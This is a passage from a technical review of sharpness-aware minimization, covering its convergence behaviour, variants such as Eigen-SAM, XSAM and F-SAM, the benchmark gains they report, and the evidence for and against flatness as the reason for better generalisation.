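In the two-weight network, each step therefore shrinks x² − y², which measures distance from the flattest point, by a fraction of about 4ηρ². With η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, that is 0.04% per step, and a run that starts near (2, 0.5) needs roughly 1,600 steps to halve x² − y². Halving ρ quadruples the number of steps needed.

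Wen and colleagues prove this for full-batch SAM. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface, that the loss curves upwards in every direction off the surface, and that the top eigenvalue stays strictly above the next one. They also require a small η and a ρ much smaller than η. Under these conditions, SAM comes within a distance of order ηρ of the surface after about ln(1/ρ)/η steps. It then moves along the surface as gradient descent on the top eigenvalue would, for a number of steps of order 1/(ηρ²), while the angle between the gradient and the top eigenvector stays of order ρ.

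Ordinary training does not meet several of these conditions. A typical run starts with η = 0.1 and lowers it towards zero while ρ stays near 0.05, so ρ becomes far larger than η. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the scores grow, so a classifier trained on it has no surface of exact minima to drift along.

### One example at a time

With a batch size of one, the gradient aligns with the eigenvector automatically. Suppose the network has a single output f(w) and fits an example exactly. The Hessian of that example's loss is then a multiple of ∇f∇fᵀ, so the loss curves only along ∇f, and near the minimum its gradient must point along ∇f too. The Hessian's one non-zero eigenvalue is also its trace. Each step therefore pushes down the trace for one example, and over many steps the average effect is to push down the trace of the whole Hessian. In the four-weight example, steps on one term lower F₁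 and steps on the other lower F₂.

SAM with a batch size of one favours the same minima as the average-direction loss, but much more strongly. It penalises ½ρ² times the trace of the Hessian, whereas averaging the loss over random moves of length ρ penalises only 1/k of that, where k is the number of weights. In a network with millions of weights, this smaller penalty is negligible.

Neither theorem covers the batches of tens or hundreds of examples that practitioners use. Wen and colleagues show why the single-example argument doesn't extend to them. If two batches have quadratic losses with different top eigenvectors, no position of the weights lines up the gradients of both. A proof for larger batches would have to describe how gradient directions vary over the whole run. This gap matters because SAM's test accuracy depends on how many examples share a perturbation.

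### How well the gradient lines up in practice

*Explicit Eigenvalue Regularization Improves Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Luo, Truong and colleagues, 2025) measured the alignment during SAM training of a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The alignment was poor throughout, and SAM was correspondingly inefficient at lowering the top eigenvalue.

Their theory describes an earlier stage of training than Wen and colleagues' does, lasting on the order of 1/η steps. During this stage SAM approximately follows the slope of

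L(w) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ² gᵀHg/‖g‖²

averaged over batches, with the g in the last term held fixed. The last term lowers the top eigenvalue only if g points along the top eigenvector. Otherwise it lowers the curvature in whatever direction g happens to have. Away from a minimum it is also the smallest of the three terms, because it carries a factor of ρ² where the gradient-length term carries ρ.

Luo and colleagues used two altered versions of SAM to test which term matters. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard image network, SAM scored 95.5%, while an explicit penalty of ρ times the gradient's length scored 95.0%. SGD scored 94.8% in their main comparison, so the penalty term seems to explain only part of SAM's advantage over SGD.

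The other version steps downhill by ρ instead of uphill, and it scored 94.4%. Luo and colleagues treat this as evidence against Wen and colleagues' theory, because the curvature term is the same for v and −v. That doesn't follow, because reversing the step also changes where the weights settle. On the loss ½λx², the reversed version settles ρ away from the minimum. A downhill step of ρ from there lands on the minimum, where every slope is zero, so the weights neither bounce nor drift. Under the theory, the reversed version should therefore do worse, as Luo and colleagues found.

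### Correcting the direction

Luo and colleagues' remedy, Eigen-SAM, tilts the perturbation towards the top eigenvector. Once every 100 batches it estimates that eigenvector by taking a random vector and multiplying it by the Hessian five times, rescaling it after each multiplication. The Hessian stretches the steepest direction most, so the vector turns towards it. Eigen-SAM then removes the part of the estimate v̂ that lies along the gradient and adds the rest, v̂⊥, to SAM's usual direction:

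v = ρ(g/‖g‖ ± α v̂⊥)

Eigen-SAM chooses the sign of v̂ that puts it on the same side as the gradient. The extra work raises the computation per step from 2 times that of SGD to between 2.05 and 2.1 times. In a test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the best α was 0.2, which turns the perturbation by at most 11 degrees. At the end of training on that task, the Eigen-SAM network had a smaller top eigenvalue and a smaller trace than the SAM network.

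XSAM, the "more faithful" implementation by Chen and Zhou, keeps SAM's perturbation but corrects the descent direction. Once per epoch, it searches for the highest nearby loss by trying 20 to 40 directions at a distance that the user sets separately from ρ. This search does not use eigenvectors. The table gives test accuracies for both methods beside the SAM baseline from the same paper.

| Method | Network | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-10, new method | CIFAR-100, SAM | CIFAR-100, new method |
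|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-SAM | ResNet-18 | 95.5% | 95.9% | 77.4% | 78.3% |
| Eigen-SAM | ResNet-50 | 95.6% | 96.2% | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Eigen-SAM | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.5% | 96.8% | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| XSAM | VGG-11 | 93.83% | 94.25% | 74.01% | 74.21% |
| XSAM | ResNet-18 | 96.59% | 96.74% | 80.93% | 81.24% |
| XSAM | DenseNet-121 | 96.97% | 97.15% | 83.81% | 83.96% |

Both methods beat SAM in every row, but differences in the training set-up evidently matter more than the alignment of the perturbation. Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate, weight decay and radius for SAM before comparing anything with it. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, their plain SAM scored 80.93%, 2.6 points above Eigen-SAM. Eigen-SAM's advantage might shrink against a baseline tuned as carefully. XSAM's gains were larger on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, where they ranged from 0.50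 to 1.01 points. On the full ImageNet, XSAM raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 77.04% to 77.22%.

Foret and colleagues found that extra ascent steps make little difference, and later tests have shown the same, although extra steps should help if SAM's benefit depended on a better search for the worst point. Chen and Zhou's SAM reached 80.93% accuracy with one step, 80.91% with the same radius divided into two steps, and 80.65% with four. In *1st-Order Magic*, Tiwary and Aananth (2024) reported 97.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one, two or three steps and 97.4% with five. By their measure, the multi-step solutions were also sharper. One uphill move raised the loss by 0.0081 to 0.0096 from these solutions, compared with 0.0048 from the single-step solution. These figures have uncertainties of about 0.003, and the measure favours single-step SAM because it uses the same one-step move that single-step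 SAM trains against.

Tiwary and Aananth also replaced the uphill direction with a random one and kept about half of SAM's gain:

| | SGD | Random direction | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 82.3% | 83.5% |

This is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which a random move of that length has almost no effect. Tiwary and Aananth took the SGD and SAM figures from Foret and colleagues' paper and ran only the random version themselves, so a difference in set-up may account for some of the gain. In an earlier comparison, Zheng and colleagues found almost no benefit from random perturbations.

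### Where the steps stop

The bounce that causes the drift also keeps SAM from converging. For example, suppose SAM starts at x = 2 on the loss x²/2, whose gradient is x, with η = 1 and ρ = 0.1. The ascent step goes to 2.1, where the gradient is 2.1, so the descent step lands on 2 − 2.1 = −0.1. Uphill is now to the left, so the next ascent step goes to −0.2, where the gradient is −0.2, and the descent step lands on −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. SAM then alternates between 0.1 and −0.1 forever. Gradient descent with the same learning rate reaches the minimum in one step.

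Si and Yun prove a general limit of this kind. For a loss with smoothness constant β, full-batch SAM with η = 1/β and a constant ρ satisfies

average of ‖∇L(wₜ)‖² over T steps ≤ C/T + β²ρ²

where C depends on β and on how far the starting loss lies above its lowest value. More training shrinks C/T but leaves β²ρ² untouched. In the example β = 1, so the leftover term is 0.01, which is exactly the squared gradient at ±0.1.

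A smaller learning rate would have helped there. Bartlett and colleagues' formula shows that lowering η to 0.1 reduces the bounce from 0.1 to about 0.005. Si and Yun use the same effect to show that full-batch SAM can get arbitrarily close to the minimum of a strongly convex loss (one whose upward curvature is at least some fixed positive amount everywhere). Longer runs need a smaller learning rate, chosen in advance, and the error remaining after T steps then falls roughly as 1/T². Gradient descent's error falls exponentially on such losses, which is much faster.

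On other losses, no learning rate removes the residual. Si and Yun's example is a sine wave with minima 1.2ρ apart. SAM stops 0.2ρ from a minimum, because an uphill step of ρ from there crosses the peak and lands exactly on the next minimum, where the gradient is zero. The gradient at the stopping point itself is about 0.17βρ. Reducing η slows SAM's approach to this point but doesn't change where the point is.

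Batches make the problem worse. When the ascent and descent steps use the same batch, as they do in practice, SAM can get stuck even if the overall loss is a simple bowl. Si and Yun construct such a loss from individual losses that curve downwards in places. The uphill steps on those losses trap the weights in an interval that excludes the minimum. They also show that, for convex losses in general, SAM can get stuck at a point of arbitrarily high loss, however small ρ is. These examples were constructed as worst cases, so they give little indication of how often this would happen in a real network.

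### Removing the floor

The cause of the residual suggests a repair. If η is at most 1/β, one step with a perturbation of length r lowers the loss by at least

(η/2)(‖g‖² − β²r²)

With r fixed at ρ, this guarantees progress only while ‖g‖ is above βρ, the level that *Stationarity Floors and Vanishing Perturbations in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* calls the stationarity floor. The paper's remedy is to clip the radius. For standard SAM the rule is

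r = min(ρ, θ‖g‖/β), with θ between 0 and 1

The perturbation keeps its full length while the gradient is large and shrinks in proportion to the gradient once it is small. Every step then lowers the loss by at least (η/2)(1 − θ²)‖g‖², and the gradient goes to zero.

In the x²/2 example with θ = 0.8, the first step still lands on −0.1. The radius is now 0.08, so the next two steps land on 0.08 and −0.064, and the distance from the minimum keeps falling by a fifth with each step. On a test function with five variables, standard SAM's gradient was still 0.007 after 20,001 gradient evaluations. The gradient fell below 10⁻¹⁰ after 273 evaluations with a clipped variant that divides by the square root of ‖g‖, and after 154 with plain gradient descent. The rule needs a value for β, which nobody knows for a large network. Any upper bound will do, but clipping then starts earlier.

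Clipping also removes the cause of the drift. Once the radius is proportional to ‖g‖, the perturbation is (θ/β)g, which is SAM without the division by ‖g‖. In *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Dai, Ahn and Sra (2023) prove that, for a class of losses that includes many with whole surfaces of minima, the total distance this unnormalised version can still travel is at most a constant times the square root of the remaining excess loss, so if it arrives close to a minimum, it stays near it. The drift formula leads to the same conclusion, since each step's drift is proportional to the square of the radius. In the clipped example, the squares of all the radii from 0.08 onwards add up to 0.018, which is less than the total for two steps at the full radius of 0.1.

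Dai and colleagues compare gradient descent with unnormalised and normalised SAM on losses that depend only on the product xy and are lowest when it is zero. Every point on the y-axis is a minimum, with curvature proportional to y². With η = 0.4 and ρ = 0.1, their formulas give stopping points near y² = 5 for gradient descent and y² = 3.7 for unnormalised SAM. Normalised SAM continues until it is close to the origin, the flattest minimum. Si and Yun's plot for (xy − 1)² shows the same pattern, with only normalised SAM moving along the curve of minima to (1, 1).

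A larger multiplier lets the unnormalised version get further but makes it less stable. On a quadratic, gradient descent is stable for learning rates η below 2/β, while unnormalised SAM diverges above 2/(β + ρβ²). With β = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 for gradient descent and 0.1 for unnormalised SAM. Normalised SAM stays near the minimum at any learning rate at which gradient descent is stable.

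Dai and colleagues also tested this on a ResNet-18, starting from a deliberately bad solution for CIFAR-10 with 100% training accuracy and 48% test accuracy. Gradient descent stayed at 48% test accuracy. SAM's test accuracy kept rising while its training accuracy remained at 100%, as one would expect if it were moving along a surface of minima. Unnormalised SAM stayed put when ρ was small and otherwise left the surface.

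Nobody starts training from such a point, and ordinary training gives less evidence that the drift helps. Andriushchenko and Flammarion removed the normalisation and found no clear difference in test error, and CAP-SAM, whose radius tends to shrink with the gradient, did better than a fixed radius. If the late drift supplied most of SAM's benefit, both changes should have made results worse. A clipped radius, which would end the drift, might therefore reduce accuracy very little. In the paper that introduced it, the clipped radius is tested only on small mathematical functions, with no claim about flatter minima.

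Lowering the learning rate η while keeping ρ fixed also shrinks the bounce, and it need not stop the drift. In the two-weight network, the bounce is proportional to the current η, while the total drift depends on the sum of all the learning rates. If η falls as 1/t, where t counts the steps, the bounce dies out but the sum grows without limit, so SAM can settle at (1, 1). Most training schedules already lower the learning rate, although they stop after a fixed number of epochs. This approach also fails on Si and Yun's sine wave and batch examples.

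## How much SAM improves test accuracy, and whether flatness is the reason

People use SAM because the networks it trains make fewer errors on test data. The original evidence comes from experiments on image classifiers that Foret and colleagues published in 2020.

### The size of the gains

A SAM step costs about as much as two SGD steps, so a comparison at equal epochs favours SAM. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Foret and colleagues corrected for this by allowing the plain runs twice as many epochs. They reported whichever plain score was better, the one at the usual length or the one at double length. These are some of the test errors, averaged over five runs:

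| Network and data augmentation | CIFAR-10, SGD | CIFAR-10, SAM | CIFAR-100, SGD | CIFAR-100, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, 200 epochs, basic | 3.5% | 2.7% | 18.8% | 16.5% |
| WideResNet, 1,800 epochs, AutoAugment | 2.2% | 1.6% | 16.1% | 12.8% |
| PyramidNet, basic | 4.0% | 2.7% | 19.7% | 14.6% |
| PyramidNet with ShakeDrop, AutoAugment | 1.6% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 10.3% |

WideResNet and PyramidNet are enlarged versions of ResNet. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images. Basic augmentation crops and flips them, and AutoAugment makes stronger changes. ShakeDrop randomly disturbs the network's layers during training to prevent overfitting. SAM's advantage on CIFAR-100 shrinks from 5.1 percentage points for the plain PyramidNet to 0.3 for the one trained with both AutoAugment and ShakeDrop.

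On ImageNet the headline figure is for ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers. After 400 epochs its error was 18.4% with SAM and 20.9% without. That overstates the gain a little, because plain training had begun to overfit by then and had done better, at 20.3%, after 200 epochs. For ResNet-50 at 100 epochs the difference was only 22.5% against 22.9%. The ImageNet results list both methods at the same number of epochs, but they can be rearranged to compare runs of roughly equal cost:

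| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | Plain, 200 epochs | SAM, 200 epochs | Plain, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.3% | 21.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 20.9% | 19.4% | 22.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.3% | 18.5% | 20.9% |

For the smallest network on the shorter training budget, using the extra computation for more epochs of ordinary training worked slightly better than SAM. SAM did better in the other five comparisons, and its advantage was largest where ordinary training overfitted.

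SAM also reduced the error in all 18 cases when Foret and colleagues fine-tuned two large pretrained networks on nine smaller or more specialised tasks, though often only slightly. On a data set of flower photographs, the error fell from 1.16% to 0.63% for one network and from 0.40% to 0.35% for the other.

Later measurements also show gains from SAM. *Friendly Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that SAM raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 96.25% to 96.58% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.90% to 80.88% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.62% to 77.14%. These comparisons did not adjust for SAM's extra computation, and on the two CIFAR data sets SAM also used twice as much weight decay as SGD, so SAM's perturbation may not account for the whole difference. On a flower data set with 1,020 images, SAM did no better than the ordinary optimiser.

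### The argument from flatness

The usual explanation of these gains is that SAM finds flatter minima than SGD does, and that flatter minima generalise better. Both claims could be true without flatness being the cause, because SAM might change something else about the network that lowers the test error and is correlated with flatness.

There is good evidence that SAM finds flatter minima. Foret and colleagues trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and estimated that the top eigenvalue of its Hessian at the end of training was about 24 with SGD and 1.0 with SAM. The ratio of the top eigenvalue to the fifth also fell, from as much as 11.4 to 2.6, so SAM did more than shrink all the curvatures by the same factor. Rescaling the layers could change these numbers without changing the network's function, but nothing suggests that SAM merely rescales. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured the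 volume of minima instead and found that SAM's were larger, with modest improvements in test accuracy.

*Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can reach the lowest training loss at a minimum that is not flat. The proof is for convex problems, where the loss surface is a single bowl or trough.

### One perturbation per batch

The link between flatness and test error is harder to defend, and the first difficulty comes from SAM itself. Its objective asks for a single perturbation for all n training examples, whereas the algorithm computes one for each batch or part of a batch. Foret and colleagues therefore defined m-sharpness. Split the training set into groups S of m examples, find the worst perturbation for each group, and average the results:

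m-sharpness = average over groups S of [max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L_S(w + v) − L_S(w)]

Here L_S is the average loss on group S. Setting m = n gives ordinary worst-case sharpness. Splitting the groups further cannot lower the value, because each part then has its own worst direction.

For example, suppose a model has one weight w and two training examples, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². At w = 0 the average loss is 1. A shared move of 0.1 in either direction raises it to 1.01, so n-sharpness is 0.01. If each example gets its own move of 0.1, both losses can rise from 1 to 1.21, so 1-sharpness is 0.21. Curvature accounts for 0.01 of that, and the other 0.20 arises because the two examples pull the weight in opposite directions.

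When Foret and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with different group sizes m, smaller groups tended to give lower test error. Sharpness measured on smaller groups also predicted the generalisation gap better than sharpness measured on larger ones.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in four ways: with no perturbation, with random perturbations, with n-SAM and with 128-SAM (one perturbation for each batch of 128). 128-SAM reduced the test error substantially, while random perturbations and n-SAM barely improved on no perturbation.

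The bound that motivated SAM is tightest for random perturbations and loosest for 128-SAM, the only one of these methods that works. The proof starts from the average loss under random perturbations. The worst-case loss over the whole data set is larger than that average, and the average of the batches' separate worst cases is larger still. The theorem can still be true with a loose bound, but it can't explain the gain from 128-SAM.

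The result is also a problem for the flatness argument. Of the methods compared, n-SAM targets the sharpness of the training loss most directly, and in the theory of the previous section, full-batch SAM lowers the top eigenvalue. If a low top eigenvalue were the reason SAM helps, n-SAM should have done well.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested two simpler reasons why small groups might help. The first is that a single uphill step finds the worst point more accurately when fewer examples are involved. It does, and for a plain network on CIFAR-10 with groups of 1,024, a 100-step search found a rise in the loss up to ten times larger than a single step did. But extra uphill steps barely change the test error, as earlier sections described, so the accuracy of the search can't be the reason. The second is that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the batch,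 is known to reduce overfitting more when the batch is small. When they replaced it with group normalisation, which does not depend on the batch, groups of 4 still did much better than groups of 256.

### Which part of the gradient matters

Li, Zhou and colleagues split the batch gradient, which SAM uses as its uphill direction, into a component along the gradient of the full training loss and a component at right angles to it, which is specific to the batch. They trained networks with different uphill directions and left the descent step unchanged.

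| Uphill direction | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole batch gradient (standard SAM) | Usually well above the base optimiser |
| Only the component along the full gradient | No gain, and often a loss |
| Only the batch-specific component | Above standard SAM |
| Gradient of a different random batch | Usually no significant gain |

Another test computed the perturbation from a larger batch that contained the original one, which brings its direction closer to that of the full gradient. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell gradually as this batch grew from 128 to 1,280 examples.

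Li, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the component along the full gradient does harm because it raises the loss on the entire data set, while the descent step that follows corrects the loss only on the current batch. A first-order expansion gives another reason why the two steps need the same batch. Write g_B and H_B for the gradient and Hessian of the batch. If the ascent step has direction u, with length 1, the descent gradient is approximately

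g_B + ρH_B u

With u = g_B/‖g_B‖, the added term is SAM's usual penalty on the gradient's length, applied to each batch separately. These gradients can all be short only if the batches agree with one another as well as with the training set as a whole. If u comes from an unrelated batch, the added term averages to ρH times the average of u, so disagreement between batches goes unpenalised. In the example with two losses, 1-SAM would penalise the disagreement between the examples, but n-SAM would not.

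Their method, Friendly SAM or F-SAM, keeps only the batch-specific component. Computing the full gradient at every step would be too slow, so F-SAM estimates it with a running average of past batch gradients:

mₜ = λmₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)gₜ

v = ρ(gₜ − mₜ)/‖gₜ − mₜ‖

(In these formulas λ sets how slowly the average changes, and is not the weight decay or an eigenvalue.) Across four networks, F-SAM was 0.14 to 0.21 points more accurate than SAM on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 to 0.45 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the gain was 0.21 points. The advantage grew with the batch size, as expected, because a large batch's gradient is closer to the full gradient. F-SAM was also less sensitive to the radius ρ. On CIFAR-100, doubling ρ from its best value cut SAM's accuracy from 80.88% to 78.83%, while F-SAM still reached 80.30%.

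Moving the weights at right angles to the full gradient leaves the training loss unchanged to first order, so F-SAM does little to find the nearby point where that loss is highest. It still generalises slightly better than SAM, which is designed to find that point.

### Whether flatter minima generalise better

Andriushchenko and Flammarion also give a direct counterexample. They trained networks to zero training error with SGD and with SAM, in batches of 128 and of 1,024, and measured the sharpness of each with m = 128. The network trained by SAM in large batches was flatter than the one trained by SGD in small batches, and it did worse:

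| Training method | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 (sharper) | 6.17% | 25.06% |
| SAM, batches of 1,024 (flatter) | 6.80% | 28.31% |

All the networks had the same weight decay and nobody had rescaled their layers, so Dinh and colleagues' objection doesn't explain the result. No measurement radius gave a flatness ranking that put all four networks in order of test accuracy. At the same batch size, though, the SAM network was flatter and more accurate than the SGD network.

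A single reversal could be an exception. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues looked for the general pattern by comparing test error with adaptive sharpness, which does not change when layers are rescaled. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which here is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher error, minus the share in which it has the lower error. A value of 1 would mean that the sharper model had the higher error in every pair.

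| Models | What varied between them | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay and other settings | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, mostly fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, epochs, augmentation and other settings | Did not identify the best models |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on a language task | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
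| ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM's radius, augmentation | Strong within groups with the same augmentation; 0.30 or −0.36 overall |
| Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | Not strongly positive even within groups; −0.68 for one measure |

CLIP is a network pretrained on images with captions, and BERT is a language model. For the CIFAR-10 comparisons, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 networks of each type and kept those with at most 1% training error. They used this cutoff because sharpness mostly reflects the slope of the loss when a network is far from a minimum. They also tried 12 definitions of sharpness, including average-case ones, and found none that was consistently linked to test accuracy.

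One argument for flatness is that a change in the data shifts the loss surface, which should raise the loss less at a flat minimum. If so, flat minima should do especially well on out-of-distribution data, meaning test data of a different kind from the training data. But the flatter CLIP models consistently made more errors on drawings, sketches and unusually difficult photographs of ImageNet's classes. The BERT models' error rates varied widely on sentences chosen to defeat shortcuts, from 45% to 95% on one group, and sharpness did not predict which models would fail.

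The learning rate accounts for some of this, because high rates lead to flatter minima whether or not they improve accuracy. When a network trains from scratch, a high rate often helps it generalise, so flatness and accuracy rise together. But fine-tuning a pretrained network such as CLIP at a high rate destroys useful features it learned from much more varied data, so flatness rises while accuracy on unusual images falls.

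This evidence is correlational and comes from models that differ in many ways at once, so it does not show what would happen if one network became flatter and nothing else changed. The BERT models come closest to that comparison because only the seed varied, but their errors on ordinary test data were nearly identical, so there was little variation in that error for sharpness to predict.

### Three cases where the flattest minima are known

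Small networks allow a cleaner test because researchers can work out exactly which minima are flattest. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) trained two-layer ReLU networks on a simple rule. Each input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. The experiments used d = 30 and 100 training examples. Sharpness here means the trace of the Hessian, which SAM with a batch size of one tends to minimise.

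| Network | Do all the flattest minima generalise? | Does SAM's solution generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With biases and layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Without biases, the flattest networks provably learn the rule once the number of examples is somewhat larger than d. This result no longer holds when the first layer has biases. A bias gives each hidden unit a threshold, and a unit with a high enough threshold can respond to one training example and no other input. A network with one such unit per example gets the whole training set right and outputs zero for every other input. With 100 examples, it is correct on 100 of the roughly 1.07 billion possible inputs. This construction is impossible without biases, because a unit that outputs zero for an input x must respond to −x unless x lies exactly on its boundary, so it responds to far more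 than one input.

One might expect such a network to be very sharp. It isn't, and the reason is a short calculation. For a network f that fits n examples exactly under squared error,

trace of H = (2/n) × sum over examples of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

Wen, Li and Ma show that each ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖² is at least 2|yᵢ|√(‖xᵢ‖² + 1). When each xᵢ has 30 coordinates of size 1 and each label has size 1, the trace can't go below 4√31, or about 22.3. Both the memorising network and a network with four hidden units that has learned the correct rule reach this limit. The trace is the same for both because the limit depends on the size of the inputs and labels, not on the rule that connects them.

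In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a much flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, but its network generalised much worse. With a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden layer's output to a fixed length, some memorising networks are again as flat as correct ones, but this time SAM reached a network that generalised almost perfectly. Flatness therefore can't explain why SAM reached that network instead of a memorising one.

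*Flat Minima and Generalization* proves a related result. In its convex setting, a sharpness-aware version of gradient descent converges to a flat minimum, but on some problems that minimum generalises strictly worse than the solutions found by ordinary gradient descent and SGD. These problems and the two-layer networks refute the claim that flatness guarantees generalisation, but they are artificial and don't show how often a practical network would behave this way.

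### Other explanations

If flatness is not the whole reason, SAM must favour good solutions in some other way. Several proposed explanations come from models simple enough to solve.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion analysed the diagonal linear network, which makes linear predictions but stores each coefficient as a difference of two squares, βᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ². They gave it a regression problem with far more coefficients than examples, in which most of the true coefficients are zero. Many settings fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent that starts from small weights ends at a solution with few large coefficients, which is the right kind here, while large starting weights lead to a solution that spreads the prediction over many. SAM behaves as if the starting weights had been smaller. If every weight starts at α, the typical effective starting size is about

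α exp(−ρA) for 1-SAM, and α exp(−ρA/n) for n-SAM

where A is the training loss added up over the whole run. With 100 examples and ρA = 1, 1-SAM shrinks the effective size to 37% of α and n-SAM only to 99%. This reproduces the contrast between small and large groups, which the generalisation bound gets wrong. The formula assumes infinitely small learning steps and a form of SAM without the division by ‖g‖.

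The formula also fits an experiment in which Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched real networks between SGD and SAM partway through training. Starting from an SGD solution and using SAM only near the end gave much of the benefit, and the weights stayed in the same valley. On CIFAR-100, networks that used SAM for up to the first 70% of the epochs and then SGD did no better than networks trained with SGD throughout. A SAM run that changed to SGD only for the last tenth kept its gain. Their explanation is that a late period of SAM can still accumulate enough loss to affect the result, and that a nearly complete SAM run has already done so.

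Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Generalize Better Than SGD?*, propose instead that SAM stops the network from memorising irrelevant detail. In their model, one patch of each image contains a signal that determines the label, and the other patches contain random noise. A two-layer convolutional network can fit the training labels by learning the signal or by memorising the noise in each image. If a hidden unit has begun to respond to the noise in one training image, SAM's ascent step raises the loss on that image and, with a suitable radius, pushes the unit's input below zero. A rectifier with negative input has zero gradient, so the descent step does not fit the unit any further to that noise.

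Chen and colleagues prove that the signal strength SGD needs to generalise grows as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, d, so it doubles when d rises from 1,000 to 16,000. For SAM, the required strength hardly depends on d. Their proof does not use the Hessian, because the slope of a rectifier network can change abruptly as units switch on and off. However, the proof uses SAM early in training and SGD for the rest, and on CIFAR-100 that order helped only when the SGD phase was short. Early suppression of noise may matter for some data, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for SAM's gains on CIFAR-100.

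SAM's effect on features can also depend on the depth of the network. Moon, Si and Yun (2026), in *Minor First, Major Last*, study classification with diagonal linear networks. With one layer, SAM and gradient descent end up with the same classifier. With two layers they share the same limit, provided that the loss goes to zero, but SAM can take a different route to it. Consider a single example with two features, of strength 1 and 2. Up to a common factor, SAM makes the coefficient of a feature with strength μ grow at the rate

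2μ(1 − ρμ/N)

where N is proportional to the length of the gradient and increases as the weights grow. Under gradient descent the second part is absent, so the rates are always 2 and 4. With ρ = 1, SAM gives:

| N | Growth rate of the weaker feature | Growth rate of the stronger feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.5 | −6.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 |

The outcome depends on the size of the starting weights. If they are very small, both coefficients shrink to zero and the network learns nothing. If they are somewhat larger, the network can rely on the weaker feature for a while before turning to the stronger one. If they are large, it relies on the stronger feature from the start, as it does under gradient descent. Moon and colleagues prove that the coefficient of a weaker feature can become many times larger than that of the strongest before the strongest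 overtakes it. They illustrate this with a network trained on handwritten digits, where SAM gave faint and background pixels more weight than gradient descent did. SAM therefore learns different features from gradient descent. Whether this helps depends on whether the weaker features carry over to new data, and background pixels usually don't.

Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, look at pairs of weight groups x and y that the network uses only through their product. They call half the difference of the squared lengths, B = ½(‖x‖² − ‖y‖²), the balancedness of the pair. SGD with very small steps leaves B unchanged, whereas SAM pushes it towards zero. In the two-weight network, to first order in ρ, B changes at the rate

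−4ρ|xy − 1|B/√(x² + y²)

SAM pulls the weights towards balance from the start of training, while the error xy − 1 is still large, so the weights do not need to be near a minimum. The result holds for any batch size, and the pull is stronger with noisier data because the gradients are larger. A balanced pair is easier to train, so part of SAM's benefit may come from better optimisation.

### The case that remains for flatness

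Defenders of flatness can drop the general law and still claim that, for a given network and data set, test error usually falls when a change of optimiser leads to a flatter minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* finds this pattern when varying the optimiser within one loss landscape. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's comparison of SAM and SGD at equal batch size also fits the claim, as do the groups of ResNets with the same augmentation. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) notes that researchers have also reaffirmed the link using measures unaffected by rescaling, although in some cases in its own experiments, models that generalised better had sharper solutions.

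Their best reply is that the failure of n-SAM counts against only one measure of flatness, the top eigenvalue, which is what full-batch SAM reduces. SAM with small groups comes closer to penalising the trace, and some of the rival explanations describe a low trace in other terms. If a diagonal linear network stores each coefficient as a product βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ and its inputs have equal scale, the trace at a minimum is proportional to the sum of uᵢ² + vᵢ². That sum is at least twice the sum of |βᵢ|, with equality when every pair is balanced (|uᵢ| = |vᵢ|). The minimum with the smallest trace is therefore balanced and has the smallest sum of |βᵢ|, which favours the few large coefficients that Andriushchenko and Flammarion credit for the gain. Minimising the top eigenvalue instead favours spreading the prediction over many coefficients, because that eigenvalue depends only on the largest one.

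This reply explains why a poor result for one kind of flatness need not discredit another. But the trace still isn't a full explanation, because Wen, Li and Ma measured flatness by the trace and found equally flat networks with opposite test results. Transformers are a further difficulty because SAM seems particularly useful for them, as Andriushchenko and colleagues note, yet sharpness, including average-case sharpness, follows test error least in these networks. A more direct test would train the same network with n-SAM and with 128-SAM until the two had equal traces. If 128-SAM still had the lower test error, its advantage would have to come from something other than the trace.

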